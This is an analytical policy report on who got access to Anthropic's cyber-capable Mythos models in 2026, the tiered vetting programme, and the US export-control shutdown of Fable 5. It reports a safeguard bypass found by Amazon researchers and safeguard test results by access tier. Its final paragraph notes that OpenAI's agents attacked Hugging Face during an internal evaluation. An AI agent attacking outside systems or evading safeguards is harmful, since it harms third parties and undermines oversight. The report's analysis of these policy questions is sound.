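Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first denied access by default. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Most are clearly keystone defenders. JPMorganChase is a less clear case, because repairing its own systems protects its customers but does little for other banks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

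| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | 56 | About 150 more organisations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 21 August | 136 | Business customers, but only to scan their own code through Claude Security |
| 10 September | 156 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (the date the European Commission confirmed it) |
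| 6 October | 182 | Security teams and individuals who qualify for one of three tiers |

The June expansion added partners in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. Judging criticality this way favours companies whose products many others use. A hospital serving one city would not meet that threshold, although the maker of its record-keeping software might.

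Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations then in Glasswing were at most 0.1 per cent of them.

The US government suspended Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic at first restored access only for approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Foreign defenders therefore lost time for reasons unrelated to their own security.

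### The wait at ENISA

ENISA's case shows that access can be delayed even after a developer agrees to it. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access to Mythos for the agency, but an ENISA official said it still couldn't use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides first had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, which a source told Agence Europe was now the priority, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

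Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. He did not say which day access began. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how OpenAI also moved faster than Anthropic in May, when its executive George Osborne wrote to the Commission to offer another new model and began contacting member states. Dealing with the EU therefore did not make Anthropic's delay unavoidable, though OpenAI may have had an easier task because the US suspension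 had interrupted Anthropic's negotiations.

Organisations that get early access to one version of a model can't assume they will get it for the next. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, was among the first organisations outside the United States to examine the original Mythos, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. British security officials feared that the same would happen with later models, according to a government source cited in ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026).

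Access for a government tester is also different from access for a defender. ENISA can learn what Mythos can do and warn others, but its tests don't repair a European bank's software. The Commission is working with ENISA on a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure test platform due by the end of 2026. The platform could shorten the next negotiation because the EU would already have a safe place to run the model.

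### Three tiers of vetted access

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of the company's other models. With the merger, Anthropic went from denying access to Mythos by default to managing that access. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
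|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, studying malicious code, confirming flaws | Simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test | Simulated attacks on power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None |

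Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. A European payment network that wants to test its most sensitive systems with this access therefore depends on foreign officials. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without new approval for the models they already used.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of how the safeguards differ between access tiers. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, five times on each of ten challenges that required a multi-step attack on a system. For ordinary users, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

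The tiers clearly affect what a user can do. But the challenges were attacks, so the results don't measure how often the safeguards hinder honest defensive work. Anthropic warns that approved users may still face refusals for work their tier allows.

OpenAI has a similar programme for approved defenders, called Daybreak. It introduced Daybreak in May and split it into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The names come from security exercises, in which a blue team defends a system and a red team plays the attacker. Both companies therefore separate everyday defence from simulated attacks, which need closer vetting because criminals could use the same skills.

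Security specialists could object that the division is artificial, because a defender often has to write an exploit, as an attacker would, to prove that a flaw is dangerous. A small team with only the defensive tier may have to send its hardest cases to someone else. The division is still useful if most teams spend most of their time on work that this tier permits, and Anthropic expects that to be true even of most companies that run critical infrastructure.

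### The euro-area banks

Euro-area banks are the clearest example of an access gap. Many banks run a mixture of systems, some decades old, which makes them good targets for a model that finds forgotten flaws. JPMorganChase had Mythos Preview from the start. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY Mellon soon had it too, according to S&P Global (2026), but as of 8 May euro-area banks still did not.

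That spring, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the supervisory board at the European Central Bank (ECB), acknowledged that the banks had no access to Mythos but told them this was "no excuse for inertia". He was especially worried that Mythos could read a security update and quickly work out which flaw it fixed. A bank that takes three weeks to install the update may be attacked through that flaw in the meantime. Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reports that he urged banks to treat minor flaws as urgent, because a model can combine several of them into a serious attack, and to search for them with the AI tools they already had.

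This was sensible advice, since a bank doesn't need Mythos to install updates faster, and other models can find many flaws. But American banks with access were already correcting hundreds or thousands of weaknesses that Mythos had identified, some within days rather than the weeks they would once have taken. European banks could work as quickly, but they didn't have Mythos's findings to guide them.

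The gap was narrower for software that banks share. If JPMorganChase finds a flaw in a widely used database and tells the maker, the maker's fix also reaches a bank in Madrid. The gap was widest for programs a bank had written for itself, because nobody with access had any reason to examine them. The Dutch bank ING tried to reduce the gap by working with suppliers that belonged to Glasswing. This could help with those suppliers' products, but less with ING's own code.

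Japan's government asked Washington for access to Mythos, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told officials in Japan that the country's three largest banks would get it by the end of May. If this is right, a bank's chances of getting access depended partly on its government's relations with the United States, which have little to do with the bank's criticality or maturity.

In May the ECB told banks to speed up technical repairs (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). In July it gave them until 31 October to close gaps in their defences against AI-assisted attacks (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The July order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. Those units had the same deadline as their local competitors, but their parent companies had been using Mythos for months.

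Euro-area banks now have more ways to get help. Anthropic's August announcement didn't restrict Claude Security scans by country, and since October any company's security team has been able to apply for Defense Access. It isn't publicly clear how many of these banks have used either. A bank that began scanning on 21 August would have started at least 136 days after JPMorganChase. One that waited for the October tiers and got an answer in two days would have had about three weeks with the model before the ECB's deadline.

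### Hospitals, utilities and poorer countries

Small organisations such as regional hospitals and municipal utilities can now also qualify for Defense Access, according to the text of Anthropic's October announcement in NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*. The models have become cheaper too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the version available in mid-November, 68 per cent less than Mythos Preview cost.

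Applicants must meet security conditions. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication, in which a password alone isn't enough to log in, and replace the keys that connect its software to the model at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived keys. These are good rules, since a criminal could use a stolen key to access the model. But a hospital with one technician may need to do a lot of work to meet requirements that are routine for a bank.

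For organisations that provide essential services but have weak cybersecurity, practical help can matter more than permission to use a model. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares warnings about cyber threats among American public bodies, to give a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders both Daybreak and hands-on training. Developers should give such organisations this kind of support. However, the pilot is small, and OpenAI started its wider programme for essential services in the United States.

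Much less is known about access in poorer countries. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June were based in more than 15 countries, but Anthropic did not list them, and it acknowledged that it needed to reach much further. A clinic in a poor country may run the same software as one in Germany and benefit when a large supplier repairs it, but it is more likely to run an old version that the supplier no longer updates. A developer could show whether its programme reaches such places by publishing the number of approved organisations by country and size, without naming them.

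### How long the head start lasted

A head start ends when attackers can use a model of similar ability. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 149 days after the Mythos announcement, and claimed that it had overtaken Anthropic's models. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies and this was only one, but it arrived three months before the forecast period began.

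Anthropic's own cheaper models also caught up. On the company's test of multistage attacks, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 was also slightly better at rediscovering known flaws. By October, anyone could buy access to a model with roughly the abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public in April. Only the model's safeguards prevented customers from using those abilities, so the defenders' advantage had come to depend on how well the safeguards worked.

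Safeguards are less reliable once anyone can download a model's weights. The estimate discussed in Singapore puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview should appear by about April 2027, and the head start would last a year at most.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these flaws have so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times larger, because only some partners answered its survey.

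A head start helps only if defenders fix the flaws they find. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched on 2 November, 209 days after the announcement. Half a year was too short for many projects to fix the flaws they had learned about. Large companies with their own engineers have probably done better, but Anthropic's survey figures don't include how many of the 129,000 flaws remain.

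### The value and risk of one more user

Advocates of wider access argue that each new user can protect systems nobody else will examine. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution creates a bottleneck, which could weaken Europe's control over its own technology. A company that decides which banks may defend themselves with the best tools has power that governments would normally want to supervise.

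The argument against giving more users early access is that each one adds another place where the model could leak. An employee might misuse it, or a criminal might steal a login. But a short list of users doesn't guarantee security either, as the reported unauthorised access to Mythos suggests.

Both arguments can be right, because applicants differ and circumstances change. The figures below are invented. Suppose each additional user has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting criminals get access to the model, which would cause $1 billion in damage. Admitting one more user then adds an expected loss of $1 million.

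| Applicant | Losses that access would prevent | Net benefit while attackers have no similar model | Net benefit once a leak would add only $20 million in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of software for 5,000 hospitals | $40m | $39m | $39.98m |
| Regional bank | $2m | $1m | $1.98m |
| Single clinic | $50,000 | −$950,000 | $30,000 |

At first the developer should admit the software maker and the bank but not the clinic. Later, when criminals can get a similar model elsewhere, a leak adds little to their abilities, so the clinic should have access too. A developer that keeps its original list for too long excludes applicants without protecting anyone. One weakness of the example is that it assumes every applicant is equally likely to cause a leak. A clinic with poor security may be ten times as likely to cause one as a software maker, in which case excluding it would still make sense later.

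The table also assumes that someone can estimate these quantities, but the damage from a leak is very uncertain. The developer bears little of the loss when an excluded bank is attacked, but it would bear much of the embarrassment if an approved user misused the model. A developer deciding alone may therefore be too cautious about admitting users, although it also has a reason to admit more because it wants to sell access.

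### Findings and patches without the model

A developer can avoid part of the choice about who gets early access by sharing the results of the model's work without letting people use the model itself. Anthropic argued in August that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far fewer opportunities to do that.

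This arrangement now has three versions. With Claude Security, a company chooses some of its code, and a Mythos model returns a list of suspected flaws with suggested fixes. In a managed service, a security firm's staff use the model for a customer, check the results and hand over only the finished work. A security firm can also build Claude into a product that carries out one defensive task and doesn't let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic has to approve each managed service and product separately, and it doesn't yet accept products that let customers instruct the model freely.

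A managed service would change the calculation for the clinic. If one firm serves 200 clinics and each avoids $50,000 in losses, giving that firm access prevents $10 million in losses for the same $1 million of added risk. The clinics also get people who know what to do with the findings, which they would not get from direct access to the model. For organisations with no security staff, a managed service is probably better than a login of their own.

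The results can still be dangerous. A list of unpatched flaws in a hospital's systems would help someone attack it, so the security firm holding the list becomes a valuable target. Even a patch can reveal a flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new, as Elderson warned. And a service that scans customers' code must check that the code is theirs. Otherwise, an attacker could copy an open-source program that thousands of companies use, present it as a private project and receive a list of its flaws.

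Scanning also requires the code, which many organisations don't have. A hospital that buys an X-ray machine usually doesn't get the source code for its software, so only the manufacturer can scan it. The hospital has to persuade the manufacturer to do so or wait.

Someone who sees only the results can't easily judge what the model missed. A clean report may mean that the code is safe, that the scan was shallow or that the safeguards blocked part of the search. A team with direct access can ask further questions and try another approach. Organisations that build widely used software or test critical systems therefore have good reason to want direct access, while most other organisations would gain more from a fix that someone else has already checked.

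## Licences and bans decided after release

A government may decide after a model's release that some users need official permission, so even a developer that chooses its users carefully can lose control over who can use the model. The US government imposed such a requirement on Anthropic in June 2026, three days after the company put Claude Fable 5 on general sale.

Lawyers use "licence" for both such permission and the contract terms under which a developer supplies its model. The two kinds of licence have different effects once people have the model.

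### Government permission and contract terms

| | Model on the developer's servers | Weights that people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Government licence | Officials can require permission for further use, and the developer must cut off anyone who lacks it | Officials can forbid people to pass copies on and can prosecute those they catch, but the copies still work |
| Contract terms | The developer can suspend a customer who breaks them | The developer can end a user's right to the model and sue, but the copy still works |

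Meta's licence for Llama 4, a model with downloadable weights, shows the limits of contract terms. Meta forbids users from creating malicious code with the model. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta can't see how a criminal uses a downloaded copy or delete that copy remotely. The terms work better on an established company, which has a reputation and assets to lose.

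A customer's contractual licence to use a model can also conflict with a government licence requirement. Legion LegalTech, an American company, had built its product on Fable 5 and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company could not exercise that right once the government required a separate licence that Anthropic did not have.

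### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had told the government about Fable 5's release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

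Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

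Accounts of what happened on 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both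 models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, but several days of talks produced no agreement. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the controls by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions were approved. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

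The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 took longer. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other American and foreign partners. The European Commission confirmed ENISA's access only on 10 September, 72 days after the controls ended. Foreign defenders were therefore still waiting on an informal arrangement with Washington after the licence requirement had ended.

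### The reasons and the dispute

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he gave no evidence for this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued more specifically that the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

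Officials already had another reason to distrust Anthropic. They had approved the company's list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that would get Mythos. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. According to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

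Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed how serious the bypass was, describing the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. The company argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop almost every new release in the industry. It later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, including a Chinese model with downloadable weights, could find the same flaws. If that is right, banning Fable 5 did very little to keep this ability from foreign spies.

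Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that Anthropic's old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check its view.

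Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order. It had spent two months warning that Mythos was too dangerous to sell, and the security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a government eventually believes a company that keeps describing its product as a munition (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Girnus has a point about the underlying model, but the warnings were about what Mythos could do without safeguards, while the dispute was about how much of that ability the bypass had exposed.

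### Whether remote use is an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it notify a particular company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. These letters take effect immediately and without public comment, and the department had already used them to block sales of advanced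 chips to China.

The regulation concerns specific countries, but the order applied to foreigners from all countries. A Canadian paralegal who used Fable 5 to check a contract needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

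The department's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could gain much of a model's ability without seeing the weights, through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

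Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers the argument that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might count as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This could justify controlling dangerous answers, but it is a weaker basis for banning every answer, including the paralegal's, and Lutnick's letter was about the models as a whole. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

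No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June to overturn the directive but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could therefore use the same theory against another company, which would know no more than Anthropic did about whether that was legal.

### Whether thin planning caused the gap

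Before June, most defenders lacked Mythos because Anthropic had deliberately limited access, so poor planning can't explain that part of the access gap. The loss of access on 12 June is harder to explain, because Anthropic's lack of preparation, the lack of a legal procedure and politics could each have caused it.

An American hospital lost Fable 5 under an order about foreigners because Anthropic had no way to separate foreign users from American ones. But a nationality check would have had to be almost perfect. If a service had 150 million foreign users, a check that caught 99 per cent of them would still give 1.5 million people access without a licence, and the company could face penalties. Many people also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the problem extends to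 internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model, where the developer may not see who is asking.

Better planning was more realistic for Mythos 5 because Anthropic knew which organisations had it. Anthropic could have asked each American partner in advance to register the employees who were citizens or permanent residents, and then kept only their logins active. A water company might then have kept Mythos throughout the two weeks before the exemption. But this would not have helped foreign partners, and Anthropic would still have lost the help of its foreign engineers, some of whom it may have needed to fix the safeguards.

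The ability to block particular tasks might have helped more than the ability to block particular users. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model, though it also stopped more harmless programming requests. If Anthropic had been ready to deploy a cruder version within hours, it could have offered that when officials demanded a fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source had an interest in blaming the company, but the claim is plausible because officials had asked for a fix before they issued the order.

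After the shutdown, Anthropic announced a team to watch for reports of new bypasses around the clock. It also proposed a shared scale for rating them, based on four questions:

- How far does the bypass take a user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Anthropic and the government could have used such a scale on 12 June, when they disagreed mostly about severity. By Anthropic's account, the bypass would have scored low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things. But a rating would have settled the disagreement only if both sides had already accepted the scale.

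The government's lack of a procedure did more to shape the order. It had no published threshold for recalling a model, had no duty to show the company its evidence, and set no conditions for restoring access. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one. An ordinary licence application, by contrast, goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

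A better procedure could have changed the timing and scope of the order. If officials had been required to record any objection before 9 June, they would have had to raise their doubts about Fable 5 before anyone depended on it. A law could still allow emergency orders after release but, for example, require the government to show the company its evidence within three days and let the order lapse after ten days unless a judge renewed it. Anthropic would then have seen the evidence by 15 June, and the order would have ended on 22 June unless renewed. The law could also require officials to consider narrower measures first, such as blocking one kind of request.

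It is harder to prove that the June order was a political choice. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results made little difference. Kessler told Congress instead that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks.

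Other facts suggest that the government was not simply pursuing a vendetta. One of Anthropic's own investors raised the alarm. The government also asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why Anthropic received the first order. However, Anthropic's tests suggest that other models could do what had caused the alarm.

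A plan can't stop officials who are determined to act against a company. Anthropic could have given officials fewer reasons to act by getting approval before adding the extra 50 organisations. A statute that required officials to explain their decisions and allowed an appeal would make a purely political order harder to defend.

Anthropic's limited planning therefore explains part of the harm, mainly Americans' loss of access and perhaps the failure to offer a quick fix. The lack of a procedure better explains why a dispute over one bypass led to a worldwide shutdown, and why the shutdown lasted so long. Hostility may have made officials quicker to use their strongest tool, but how much can't be determined from the public evidence.

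### European powers and American review

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model already on the market, but doesn't require the developer to get permission before release. The developer of a model with systemic risk, meaning one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

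Before requiring a measure, the Commission can start a discussion with the developer, and may accept binding promises instead. If a developer refuses to take a required measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The developer can respond before the fine is imposed and can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

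If the Commission had received Amazon's report, it could have tested Fable 5 and asked for a better filter before considering withdrawal. This would probably have been slower than Lutnick's letter, which is a disadvantage if attackers are already using a bypass. A European withdrawal also wouldn't stop a criminal in another country from using the model against a hospital in Lyon. Although the law includes a power of recall, neither the Commission nor Meta can retrieve downloaded weights.

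The United States has concentrated on reviewing models before release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models early, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, but it has no permanent legal standing.

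Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, established voluntary federal vetting of models for up to 30 days before release. It also lets developers work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but industry representatives argued that a longer review would slow their releases. In the final order, Trump expressly disclaimed any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains.

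Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they didn't follow the voluntary route. A company that saw a competitor lose its best model for 19 days is unlikely to treat that route as optional. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as a short-term step and asked for a repeatable process.

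| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Duties to notify, assess and reduce risk, but no permission needed | Voluntary review of up to 30 days |
| After release | The Commission can require fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commerce Department has used export controls, on disputed authority |
| Company's chance to respond | Written into the law | Negotiation, or a lawsuit |
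| Published rules | Yes | The order is public; the testing framework was still unpublished in September |

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records through a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that even then, almost nobody knew what the framework contained. Participating companies may know more, but a hospital can't tell which dangers the government tests for or whether a model on sale has passed.

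In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the order and argued that people should not have to take AI's most consequential outputs on faith. The government could start by publishing the tests and a short summary of each result, leaving out details that would help an attacker. But in June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

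### The case for licensing before release

Refusing permission before release disrupts far less than a recall, because no hospital or law firm depends on the model yet. If the model's weights will be downloadable, a refusal can work only before release. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else, and having to satisfy the regulator to get a licence before selling anything gives it a reason to share what it knows.

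A licence could also require preparations that most developers have only partly made, such as a tested way to restrict the model within two hours and a fund for repairing other people's software. Competitors would have to meet the same conditions, so a careful developer wouldn't lose customers by meeting them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported a version of this idea days before the directive. He argued that the government should be able to block a model that independent testers found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how such a system is designed, since a large company can afford reviews that a small competitor can't.

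### Delay, favouritism and unlicensed rivals

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and whether people can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. In an invented example, one model in 50 would cause $20 billion in harm, and a review has a 50% chance of catching it, so each review prevents $200 million in harm on average. Each day of delay costs customers and defenders $5 million.

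| Delay from the review | Net benefit if no rival offers the same ability | Net benefit if rivals would cause half the harm anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $150m | $50m |
| 30 days | $50m | −$50m |
| 90 days | −$250m | −$350m |

A review that runs alongside the developer's own tests might delay a release by only ten days, which would make it worthwhile in both columns. The 90 days in the first American draft would not be worthwhile in either column if they all came after the developer had finished testing. The answer depends on the numbers used, and nobody has a good estimate of how many dangerous models a review would catch.

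Favouritism is a risk whenever an official can approve one company and refuse another. Lutnick chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 and could remove any of them without publishing a reason. In *The Once And Future Fable #4*, thezvi repeats a test from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who asked how people would have reacted if a President Kamala Harris had restricted Grok, Elon Musk's model, for no stated reason. The test is useful because the next administration inherits any licensing power. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, warns that established companies could capture the process and that only a few models would be approved. Published criteria, independent testers and a right of appeal would reduce both dangers. It would also help to set a deadline after which the developer could release the model unless the regulator had refused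 it in writing.

Licensing may also help rivals that don't need a licence. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, objects that criminals don't care about export rules and that restrictions would leave the United States behind. His point about criminals is stronger when they can already download an equally capable model than when the new model is well ahead of everything else. A regulator could therefore require licences only for models that are clearly more capable than any available to download. It could also require foreign companies to get a licence before selling in its market, though it couldn't stop people from downloading a foreign model's weights.

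After a sudden ban, foreign customers may look for other models. A European bank that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to choose a weaker model that the US government can't switch off. European officials complained in June about depending on American decisions. A licence granted before release, with clear limits on when the government could revoke it, would give the bank more certainty than the voluntary system does.

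Licensing releases would still not cover what developers do with models they haven't released. The critic thezvi points out that companies kept training better models while Fable 5 was offline, and that the threat of restrictions might lead them to keep their best models for internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a licence required only at release would have come too late. To prevent a similar attack, a regulator would need powers over how developers test and contain their models as well as when they sell them.
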